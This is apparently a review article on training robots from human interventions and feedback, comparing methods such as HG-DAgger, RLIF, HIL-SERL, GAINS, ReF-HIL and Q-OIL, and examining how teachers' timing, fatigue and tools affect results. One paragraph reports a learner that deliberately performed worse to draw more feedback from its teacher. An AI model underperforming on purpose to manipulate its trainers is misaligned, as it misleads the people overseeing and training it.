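Without demonstrations or interventions, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. Flipping the object is mostly one quick movement, and most of the methods learned it well from demonstrations and practice. The other two tasks require continual small adjustments as parts touch and slip. On those tasks, even ten times the usual number of demonstrations did not make up for the lack of interventions.

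### What an intervention tells the learner

A single intervention gives the learner several kinds of information. Suppose a robot inserting a memory card acts alone for 39 steps, the teacher steers it from step 40 to step 54, and it then finishes the job alone. The steering shows the robot what to do in a situation it got into by itself. The takeover suggests that something had gone wrong shortly before step 40. The lack of an earlier takeover suggests that the earlier steps were acceptable, although the teacher may just have been waiting to see what would happen.

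Three well-known systems, HG-DAgger, RLIF and HIL-SERL, treat the parts of this episode differently.

| Part of the episode | HG-DAgger | RLIF | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–38, teacher silent | Not used | Reward of 0 | Ordinary experience |
| Step 39, just before the takeover | Not used | Reward of −1 | Ordinary experience |
| Steps 40–54, teacher steering | Actions to imitate | Reward of 0 | Experience to replay more often |
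| Card inserted | Not used | Not used | Reward for success |

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed *HG-DAgger* to make DAgger less awkward for human teachers by avoiding its constant switching of control. The teacher alone decides when to take over and when to hand back control. The program records the teacher's actions only while the teacher has control, adds them to the earlier demonstrations and retrains the policy by supervised learning.

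The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner took over more of the driving. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that these drives were too short to provide strong statistical evidence.

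HG-DAgger also used the timing of takeovers to set a warning threshold. The learner consisted of several neural networks, and the program measured how much their outputs disagreed at the moment the teacher stepped in. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. The finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. The takeovers therefore contained information about danger, but HG-DAgger used it only to assess the policy, not to train it.

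### RLIF: learning to avoid takeovers

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, made the takeover itself the training signal. They reasoned that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, and a learner that imitates this learns to brake late. It would be better for the learner to avoid getting so close. Their algorithm needs no task reward:

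1. Fill the memory with a few demonstrations, each step with a reward of 0.
2. Let the learner act while the teacher watches.
3. If the teacher takes over, give the learner's last step before the takeover a reward of −1. Give all other steps 0.
4. Store every step, whoever was in control.
5. Train the learner on the memory by reinforcement learning, then return to step 2.

The training method must be able to learn from actions the learner did not choose. Q-learning and related methods can do this, and they also pass the penalty back to the steps that led to the takeover.

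In theory, the learner's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

min(G_judge, G_teacher) + δε/(1 − γ)

G_teacher is the shortfall of the teacher's own actions, and G_judge is the shortfall of the policy the teacher uses as a standard when deciding whether to step in. The teacher tolerates actions up to δ worse than this standard, and ε is a rate of disagreement between the learner and these two policies. A teacher who acts poorly but judges well can therefore train a good learner. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only G_teacher.

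In simulations, much depended on how well the teacher judged when to step in. In one test, a two-legged robot learned to walk from a simulated teacher that scored only about 20 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The researchers varied the quality of the value estimates that the teacher used to make this judgement.

| Basis for stepping in | RLIF's final score |
|---|---|
| Estimates from expert walking | 103 |
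| Estimates from fair walking | 67 |
| Estimates from very poor walking | 34 |
| Random moments | 19 |

HG-DAgger scored 12 with the same poor teacher. In tests with a person and a real robot arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance, and it succeeded in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. Training for both tasks started from five mediocre demonstrations.

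A learner trained only on takeovers has no direct incentive to finish the task. If the teacher let a robot stand still without taking over, standing still would earn 0, the highest possible return. RLIF therefore works only if the teacher also steps in when the robot does nothing.

### HIL-SERL: interventions with a task reward

HIL-SERL, a system by Luo, Xu and colleagues, restores the task reward. Before training, a person steers the robot to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns from camera images to tell success from failure, and the robot receives a reward only when the classifier detects success.

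The system has two memories. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other holds everything that happens during training. The program stores the teacher's corrections in both and the learner's own steps only in the second. Half of each training batch comes from each memory, so the teacher's actions make up a far larger share of the batches than of the total experience. The learner is not trained to imitate those actions, however, and an action from either memory gains value only if it leads towards success.

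The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger on five of the tasks. Both had the same number of training episodes and similar numbers of interventions, and the researchers tested each policy 100 times.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 and 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 and 6.7 |
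| Fitting a dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 and 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 and 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 and 7.2 |

The learner is faster than an imitator because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas the imitator also copies the teacher's hesitations. Even after a hundred successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which would matter on an assembly line.

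How the teacher intervenes affects the result. Luo, Xu and colleagues recommend short, specific corrections and warn against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and completing the task. With such takeovers, success regularly follows the learner's mistakes. The learner's value estimates for the states before the takeover then become too high because they don't account for the teacher's role in that success.

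### Does a takeover mark a mistake?

RLIF's penalty assumes that the step before a takeover was bad. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people familiar with steering robots. Each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, for a total of about 200,000 steps. The researchers also trained an expert policy for each task, which let them estimate how good every state and action was.

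By this measure, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but it had recently made little progress or lost ground. People seem to have stepped in because they had lost patience with a stalled attempt. A rule based on recent progress predicted interventions better than one based on the latest action, but neither was accurate. Only 17.5% of the moments that the progress rule flagged were interventions, compared with 11.4% for the action rule and 8.4% for random guesses.

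The corrections were poor too. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. About 30% of the interventions left the robot further from success than it was before. These figures may somewhat understate the quality of the corrections, because they were measured against an expert policy. If the expert always grasps an object from the right, a person who starts to grasp it from the left will appear to move the robot further from success. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs that people and trained robots did prefer different solutions.

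In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. RLIF's robot arm acted ten times a second, so a 3.3-second shift would move the penalty by 33 steps in an episode of at most 50. Every video showed a failure, so the experiment could not measure how often people step in when the robot would have succeeded.

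The harm depends on why the teacher intervenes at the wrong time. If a teacher always steps in late, the penalty falls on an action after the mistake, perhaps a sensible attempt to recover. Reinforcement learning can correct much of this because it passes the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mistake that reliably leads to a takeover 33 steps later receives 72% of the penalty. But the recovery attempt is penalised as well, and the learner may take a long time to discover that the attempt was worth making.

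A teacher who steps in early does more lasting damage with a method like RLIF than with HIL-SERL. Suppose the robot approaches the slot at an unusual angle that would have worked, but the teacher takes over. Under RLIF, the approach earns −1, and the learner never observes that it would have succeeded. HIL-SERL doesn't penalize the approach, though its learner also doesn't observe how the attempt would have ended.

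The supervisor's impatience is partly useful because it gives RLIF's learner a reason to keep moving, since a human will eventually take over from a robot that stands still. But the reward of −1 falls only on the last step before the takeover, so it penalizes one action for a delay that built up over many.

These findings also weaken some of the evidence for RLIF. Its simulated teachers usually stepped in when the latest action was bad, a rule that fitted real people less well. When Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods, simulated teachers using the progress rule put them in the same order as real teachers did, but those using the action rule did not.

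### GAINS: allowing for a range of outcomes

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed GAINS, a system in which success earns 10 and the step before a teacher takes over earns −1. If teachers step in at inconsistent moments, the same action in the same state will sometimes lead to success and sometimes to the penalty. An ordinary Q-learner stores only the average return for each action, while GAINS estimates the whole range of possible returns.

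During training, GAINS compares possible actions by the average of their less favourable outcomes, which were the lowest 70% in one experiment. Suppose one action returns 10 in four cases out of five and −1 in the fifth, while another always returns 7. The first has a higher overall average, 7.8, but its lowest 70% of outcomes average about 6.9, so GAINS chooses the second. This steers the learner away from actions that often provoke a takeover.

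In a simulated task of pushing boxes into place, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF and 67 more than HIL-SERL. On two easier tasks, a method that imitates the better actions matched GAINS and learned faster. On real robots, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and to insert a USB plug with over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug, perhaps because the operator could not see the contact clearly and stepped in late.

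It is less certain that GAINS succeeds because it handles inconsistent timing of interventions. Success at pushing boxes fell by 13.4 points when GAINS no longer chose actions cautiously. It fell by 30.7 points without a change to the training loss that lets the large reward for success have its full effect. That change would help in many tasks with rare rewards. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene but trained policies supplied the corrections, so the corrections were better than most people's would be.

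### ReF-HIL: a floor and a fence

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's successes as a minimum standard. A separate program learns what the teacher would do in each state and how much return to expect, using demonstrations and takeovers that ended in success. If the learner's own estimate for that action falls below this reference, a penalty during training pushes it up, but the estimate is free to rise above the reference. This helps early on, when the learner has never completed the task and would otherwise undervalue the first steps of a long sequence.

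The system also ranks up to ten of the learner's steps before each takeover (one second of movement) below the teacher's likely action. This partly allows for a teacher who intervenes late, but if the teacher intervenes early, the system will penalize more good steps than RLIF would.

Its third component, the "Human Action Fence", limits the learner to actions resembling those that people took in similar states. Among these, the learner can choose whichever action has the highest estimated value, with no penalty for differing from the teacher. Training pulls the policy back if it strays outside the fence. When the researchers added an imitation penalty inside the fence on a cable-routing task, the success rate after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%.

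| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into position | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cable branches | 5% | 0% | 95% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, depending on the task. HIL-SERL scored much lower than in its own study, where it succeeded every time. Training time may explain part of the gap, since HIL-SERL had needed 2.5 hours to learn to plug in a USB connector. The new tests also used a different robot and an adapted version of the program. The two studies suggest that results on real robots depend heavily on the set-up and on who tunes it.

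The reference values mattered most on long tasks. Without them, success at cable routing fell from 95% to 46.7%. The fence helped on four tasks but hurt on the fifth, fitting a gear. Without the fence, the robot fitted the gear every time and took about half as long, probably because the human corrections for that task were inconsistent and the fence had kept the robot close to them.

### Q-OIL: a bonus for following the teacher

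Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded from their data that corrections are better treated as suggestions than as instructions. Their method, Q-OIL, gives each step under the teacher's control a small bonus b, so the learner tries similar actions and finds out whether they work. It does not penalise the step before the takeover.

A plain bonus would reward the learner for getting into trouble. Suppose the robot jams the card, the teacher steers for ten steps, and each step earns a bonus of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning would pass about 0.95 back to the move that jammed the card, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for completing the task. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of estimates:

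Q_task(s, a) moves towards r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Q_bonus(s, a) moves towards r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The learner chooses actions by Q_bonus, but both formulas use Q_task to value everything after the current step. So the bonus raises the value of the teacher's actions, but not the value of the earlier move that made the teacher step in. In a small grid world, a learner with a single set of estimates overrated every state it had visited and got stuck. As the robot improves and the teacher steps in less, bonus steps make up less of its experience, and the task reward increasingly determines what it does.

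Four people trained simulated robots with six methods on two tasks. Q-OIL did best, while RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn in the time available. On three tasks with a real arm (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less intervention. Only one person supervised each of these three tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how much teachers differ.

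Q-OIL can also improve a robot that starts with a large pretrained model. A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials. Reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections but no bonus never succeeded, although a human took over 36 times during its training, compared with 17 times for Q-OIL. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and the other method in 3 of 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

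No study has yet compared GAINS, ReF-HIL and Q-OIL, and the best choice may depend on the teacher. When Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the skill of a simulated teacher, most methods learned well from a perfect one, and HG-DAgger was competitive even though it used no task reward. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teachers, which succeeded on their own only about half the time.

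## How the teacher's condition and tools affect training

The same person can teach well or badly depending on how quickly they can react, how tired they are and what controls they are using. In the survey *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) explain that the choice of guidance affects the training data by limiting what the teacher can express and by affecting how well they can express it. For example, someone who has to rank two equally bad grasps can't show the robot a good one, while someone who demonstrates the grasp can, but may fumble with the controls.

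### Reaction time and lag

Teachers react at different speeds, but GUIDE shifts every teacher's scores back by the same amount in a given task to allow for reaction time. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays by trying the tasks themselves. In the hide-and-seek game, people with faster reflexes trained better learners, probably because their scores lined up more closely with the actions they meant to judge. Measuring each teacher's delay might remove some of the differences in how well teachers train learners.

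Slow equipment causes similar problems for people who demonstrate a task by remote control. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by a team with over 200,000 hours of recorded robot work, gives a simple formula for the time between a command and the picture of its result:

T = T_command + T_processing + max(T_part) + T_video

The third term is the delay of the slowest body part that the task needs. Suppose sending the command takes 20 milliseconds, processing takes 30, the arm takes 80, the gripper takes 150 and the video takes 100. The total is 300 milliseconds, and a faster arm would not reduce it because the gripper is slower.

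The team measured the effect of delay by having people steer a simulated robot hand to a target. For a target 2 cm across, the average time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds of delay and 62 seconds with 800. People overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then reversed. Cutting the delay below about 100 milliseconds brought little further benefit. Some programs that smooth the operator's movements took less than a hundredth of a millisecond to run but delayed the motion by more than 200 milliseconds, so timing the computation alone would not reveal the delay.

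Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, list other reasons why someone supervising a learner may step in late: distraction, errors that only become visible as they build up, and growing trust in the learner. Late takeovers show the learner how to escape from serious trouble but not how to avoid it. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equally large sets of takeovers, and its average reward fell from 4,165 with prompt takeovers to 3,714 with moderate delays and 3,343 with long ones.

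One remedy for late interventions is to ask teachers afterwards how late they stepped in, on a four-point scale from "a minor mistake" to "too late to prevent a crash". The program turns the answers into comparisons. Behaviour that made even a tolerant teacher step in must be worse than behaviour that a stricter teacher allowed to continue. The program uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn a cost for each action from these comparisons, and trains the learner both to imitate the corrections and to avoid high-cost actions.

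On a simulated motorway with human supervisors, learners trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Some of that gain came from extra practice runs with no supervisor, and the figure rose to 50% when these were left out. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout and at a junction. The supervisors' delays were partly artificial, because the researchers told them to tolerate more as the learner improved. But Zhu, Meger and Dudek found that people often intervened late without being told to, sometimes because they were waiting to see whether the learner would recover.

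### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

Teachers with another job to do can't watch the learner all the time. A designer can prompt them for feedback at set moments or let them give it when they choose. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, compared these two approaches in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Forty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets sorted crates in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes while a humanoid robot brought the crates and took them away. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to show whether the robot had kept enough distance from them and from two other robots. Twenty-one received a prompt to rate the robot after every third crate it delivered to a conveyor belt. The other 23 could open the rating window whenever they liked.

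People who were prompted gave more ratings, an average of 9.2 each compared with 5.2 for those who chose their own moments. However, 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, against 78% of the self-timed ones. Multiplying these figures suggests that the self-timed group gave about 1.2 negative ratings each, and the prompted group about 0.6. An agent that has to learn when it has come too close might therefore learn more from the self-timed ratings, even though there were fewer of them.

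The self-timed ratings also agreed better with a safety questionnaire everyone completed afterwards. In the self-timed group, people who had felt less safe gave a smaller share of positive ratings, but this link was much weaker in the prompted group. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9. This is good evidence that timing mattered, but the effect could be small or large.

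Coroiu and colleagues conclude that prompting produced the extra ratings without extra effort. They found no credible difference in workload, but the 95% interval, from −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalised scale, is wide enough that there could still be a real difference.

The researchers point out that their prompts may have encouraged approval, because each one appeared just as the robot had finished a delivery. A prompt straight after a close pass might have drawn more complaints. The wording may also have encouraged approval. The robot always stopped when it came within a metre of anyone, so in one sense its distance was always "sufficient". All the participants came from the researchers' own institute. A game engine steered the robot and no learner trained on the ratings, so the experiment didn't test whether self-timed feedback would produce a safer robot.

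### Fatigue and practice

Equipment affects how long a person can keep teaching. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports nine test sessions with an ordinary screen and nine with a virtual-reality headset. On average, people felt discomfort after 62 minutes with the screen and 19 minutes with the headset. The headset average excludes two sessions, of 3 and 8 minutes, as outliers; including them lowers it to about 16 minutes. Headsets make it easier to look around and bend down, so the paper recommends them for tasks that involve moving about, and screens for long shifts at one workstation.

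Practice makes operators much more productive. Six operators who started at about 180 to 400 successful items an hour reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. Beginners tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators moved several at once.

Better controls can bring some of that benefit immediately. The team timed people as they used a robot to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. When the hand controllers operated every part of the robot, the median time was 35.7 seconds. It fell to 26.7 seconds when a program worked out the waist movements, and to 16.7 seconds when the operator's headset also steered the robot's head and wheels. The operators no longer had to switch the controllers between body parts, a step that leaves pauses in the recording.

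### What the learner picks up from awkward demonstrations

A successful demonstration can still contain movements that were needed only because of the equipment. The same team trained robots on demonstrations with detours and found that the robots reproduced about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. Perhaps the jerks varied between demonstrations and partly averaged out, as random errors do in behavioural cloning. When 80% of the demonstrations contained detours, the robot took 29% longer to do the task.

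The teacher's view of the scene also affects training. In one experiment, a robot had to pick up a block outside its field of view, using the nearer hand. The team compared three ways of demonstrating the task and tested each trained robot in 30 trials.

| How the teacher worked | Robot chose the nearer hand | Robot moved the block successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and could see the block | 50% | 33% |
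| Watched through the robot's camera but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing a hand | 100% | 60% |

In the first two cases the learner had to guess, just as a learner with only a camera must guess when to brake if the driver it copies brakes for sirens. Teachers had to include the search for the block in the demonstration, because even when given the robot's view, they could still act on what they knew.

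### Skill and ability

Some training methods depend more than others on a skilled teacher. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one at pushing a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed an average of 99 steps and the unskilled one 125. After an hour of training with both people, HG-DAgger succeeded 63% of the time on average, but the lower end of its confidence range was 40%. The study's own method, which uses reinforcement learning, varied less, but two people are too few to tell how large the advantage is.

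*Learning Where it Matters* (2026) also found that demonstrations from an expert and a novice operator differed in quality, and that robots trained on them succeeded at different rates. Its solution is an automatic system that takes over much of the teacher's work. The system practised only the hardest part of each task and collected three to five times as many attempts in the same time, partly because nobody had to reset the scene between attempts.

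GUIDE provides the broadest evidence about differences between teachers. Before teaching began, Zhang and colleagues gave their 50 participants six short tests. Besides the reflex test, these included lining up a ball with a distant target, predicting where a moving ball would go and recognising a maze from a video of someone moving through it. People who ranked higher overall trained better learners. The best predictors were two puzzles that involved mentally rotating shapes and fitting them together.

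The result could mean that people with good spatial skills notice sooner whether a learner is exploring a maze sensibly. People who try harder might also do better at both the tests and the teaching. *Pref-GUIDE* treats the link as undesirable, since a training method should work for anyone. GUIDE already came closer to this than Deep TAMER, because more of the 50 people could bring a learner up to any given level in the two mazes. GUIDE's task reward may have made up for some weak teaching.

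### Hand-guiding, joysticks and gestures

A person can demonstrate a movement to a robot arm by taking hold of the arm and guiding it. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a joystick and with hand gestures picked up by a motion sensor. Eight people used each method for three tasks in several variants, giving 168 demonstrations in all. The robot then replayed each recording at least three times, except for a few that were unsafe.

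| Task | Hand-guiding | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88% success, 17 seconds | 99%, 26 seconds | 93%, 38 seconds |
| Touching a point with a probe | 83%, 19.5 seconds | 80%, 39 seconds | 72%, 42 seconds |
| Wrapping a cable | 58%, 24 seconds | 53%, 65 seconds | 49%, 75 seconds |

Hand-guiding was always the fastest way to record one demonstration, and it did best on the two tasks that required careful turning of the tool. The joystick was best for the peg task, which mostly needed a straight approach from above. With the joystick, people had to split each movement into separate shifts and turns and think about which button to press. They rated its mental demand at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.7 for hand-guiding. Gestures were about as demanding as the joystick, and the sensor sometimes lost track of the hand.

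These success rates measure how well the robot repeated a recording in the same conditions. Vanc and colleagues did not train a policy, so a method that gives good replays might still give poor training data. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) did train policies and got the best results from a mixture of demonstrations collected with different methods. Combining hand-guiding with virtual reality could increase the variety of situations in the data or make the actions more consistent.

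The two studies also found different preferences. Five of the eight people in Vanc and colleagues' study preferred hand-guiding for future use, but most participants in *How to Train Your Robots?* chose remote control for collecting demonstrations on a large scale. This may be because moving a robot arm by hand is pleasant for 20 seconds but tiring over a whole day. Participants in the second study also found virtual reality mentally demanding and frustrating, although it is a popular way to collect data.

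### Telling demonstrators what the robot can do

Demonstrators can also work without a robot, by doing the task with a hand-held gripper that records their movements. This feels natural, but people move in ways that the robot can't copy. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by predicting whether the robot could follow each movement and giving the person feedback. One form of feedback vibrates the handle as soon as the person moves too fast or reaches too far. The other shows the whole movement on a screen afterwards, with the difficult parts in a different colour.

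Fifteen people, in three groups of five, demonstrated how to insert a peg while avoiding an obstacle. Robots trained on their demonstrations succeeded in 90% of trials when the demonstrators had both screen and vibration feedback, 78% with the screen alone, and 66% with vibration alone. When the demonstrators had no feedback, the robots never succeeded.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the feedback. Everyone gave 30 demonstrations without feedback first, so the later ones also benefited from practice. In addition, only the training method for the feedback groups discarded movements that the robot couldn't follow. Still, the feedback probably accounts for much of the gap, because people without it often moved outside the robot's workspace, while people with it gradually learned to stay inside.

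Immediate feedback also had a drawback. In a second task, tracing circles at a steady speed, people who received only vibration reported significantly more effort and frustration. Those who received both forms of feedback had less of this problem, and they tended to rate the vibration as more useful.

*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that most research on demonstration quality filters out bad demonstrations after collection and does little to help operators improve while they work. Existing feedback is often a score and a replay, which show operators that something went wrong but not why.

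### Letting laypeople explain as well as show

Many people can describe good driving better than they can drive in an unfamiliar video game. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets teachers combine demonstrations with instructions such as "slow down at turns". A language model turns the instructions into a small program that specifies which facts about the road affect the steering and the pedals. The demonstrations then set the numbers in the program, such as how sharply to steer when the car is off centre. Because the program has few numbers and uses only those facts, the learner is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in imperfect driving.

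In the experiment, 34 people taught a simulated racing car, and 29 of them had little or no experience of developing AI. Half gave instructions and demonstrations, and the other half gave only demonstrations, from which an ordinary neural network learned. Each person decided when to stop teaching. On the track used for teaching, the two groups' cars drove about equally fast, but the people who gave instructions had used 44% less demonstration data. Their cars were faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when researchers added random errors to the controls. The differences were 8 to 11 points on a speed scale where both groups had averaged about 50.

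Both parts of the method were necessary. Performance fell when the language model wrote the program without the teacher's instructions, and also when the instructions were used only to choose the inputs to an ordinary network. People rated the two systems as equally easy to use. Those who gave instructions took about seven minutes longer on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

The teachers could not tell how much more robust their cars were. People who gave instructions expected better driving on the familiar track than the other group did, but expectations for new tracks did not differ detectably. This matters when a layperson has to decide whether a learner has had enough training. The learner also can't follow an instruction to drive faster than the demonstrations, because it takes all its numerical values from them. The experiment gave the car exact measurements of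 the road, which a real robot would have to work out from camera images.

### Showing the teacher how the learner is doing

A teacher who can see what the learner has understood might teach for longer and choose better moments for feedback. Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested this in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), with TAMER learners that played Tetris. They analysed the results of 51 people, who could train a learner over the internet as often as they liked for seven days. One group saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, another saw a chart of the learner's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

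The program based its uncertainty on the three most similar board positions that had already received feedback. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are their distances from the current position, nearest first, the uncertainty is

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

With distances of 2, 4 and 6, the bar is 3.2. Once the teacher presses a button, the current position counts as the nearest one, at a distance of 0, and the bar drops to 1.2. The drop is the same whether the teacher gives praise or blame, and whether the judgement is right or wrong.

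| Chart | Training time compared with no chart | Amount of feedback compared with no chart | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 927 |
| Performance | 2.2 times | 1.7 times | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 1.3 times | 3.9 times | 645 |

Both charts made people teach more. Li and colleagues explain the last column with the maxim "you get what you measure". People who saw the game scores tried to improve the scores, while people who saw the uncertainty tried to shrink the bars, even if that meant giving poor feedback. The explanation fits the formula, but the evidence for it is weak because neither difference in final performance was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and 0.24). The effects on the amount of feedback were clearer.

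Learners can also get more feedback by behaving badly. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues describe, a learner deliberately performed worse whenever its teacher's feedback slowed down. It received more feedback but ended up performing less well.

The effect of encouragement may also wear off. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), one group of teachers received feedback that took account of what they were trying to teach, and another received feedback on the robot's performance. After the first round of positive feedback, 54% of the first group and 47% of the second taught more. By the fifth round, these shares had fallen to 29% and 27%.

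A description of what the learner has understood may be more useful than a chart. *InterPReT* shows teachers a plain-English summary of the learner's strategy, and some participants adopted its vocabulary. After a summary used the word "border" for the program's measure of a sharp corner, one teacher used the same word to specify when the car should accelerate. But a display can mislead teachers about how the learner uses their guidance. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (2026) examines this mismatch in earlier robot-teaching studies by comparing how each robot learned with how the study conveyed the robot's updates to its teacher.

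### Small samples and simulated teachers

Research on these questions often involves few people, and seldom the ones who would eventually do the teaching. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records and reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to robots and the researchers measured effects on both the people and the robots. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Even in the larger studies, the participants did not represent the robots' intended users. Five studies measured satisfaction and five measured mental workload, but only one measured trust and only one measured perceived safety. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize research on live feedback, where most studies had fewer than ten teachers, often including the system's designers.

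Algorithm designers are poor substitutes for other teachers because they know what kind of feedback their algorithm needs. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, cite a study in which people who were not roboticists taught a robot differently from roboticists, which changed how well some algorithms worked. In earlier work, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues found that video game experience was related to how people flew a drone by remote control.

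Many researchers avoid the difficulty by using a program as the teacher, often a partly trained learner. The program can easily give thousands of judgements, and the researcher can set its error rate exactly. But Taylor and colleagues, who include their own work in the criticism, argue that nobody knows how closely such programs resemble human teachers. A method tuned on a program may need different settings for a person.

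Zhu, Meger and Dudek note that most robotics research on learning from comparisons uses programs that always choose the clip with the higher true reward. Such consistent choices don't show how close two clips are, so simulated judges may be both too reliable and too uninformative. Zhu, Meger and Dudek still used a simulated teacher for their own humanoid because the task was too hard for a person to control.

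Researchers can check a simulated teacher against real ones, as the Q-OIL study did. To make experiments with people easier, Taylor and colleagues built HIPPO Gym, a free platform that lets volunteers teach learners through a web browser. Researchers could use it to recruit hundreds of people from more varied backgrounds, but only for tasks that work on an ordinary computer.

Larger samples would not show how teaching changes with experience, because most of the experiments were brief. Li and colleagues gave people a week, but the operators who became two to four and a half times as productive needed more than a month. Five of the eight people who compared hand-guiding, joysticks and gestures had never guided a robot by hand, and seven had never controlled one with gestures. They might have ranked the three methods differently after a few weeks of practice.

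## How this training helps or harms the relationship between people and agents

Training an agent can change how the teacher sees and works with it. Researchers have measured several parts of this relationship, which is too vague to measure as a whole. They compare people's trust in a system with its accuracy and check whether people's input changes what it does. They also ask what teachers believe a robot has learned, measure what a person and an agent achieve together, and record whether people want to return to a system that has worked badly for them. Some of the evidence on trust comes from experiments with image and text classifiers, so it applies to teaching robots only by analogy.

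### Trust after correcting a system

People tend to trust a team leader more if the leader considers their input, and less if the leader ignores it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected people to react to software the same way. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes where a program had supposedly found human faces. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes by hand and put mistakes in 18 of the photographs.

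One group corrected the boxes and believed the program would learn from their corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each result right or wrong and believed their answers would go to the researchers. In each group, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the program's accuracy and trusted it less, even when it improved. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have to fix them. Too little trust can be dangerous. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted, and accidents increased.

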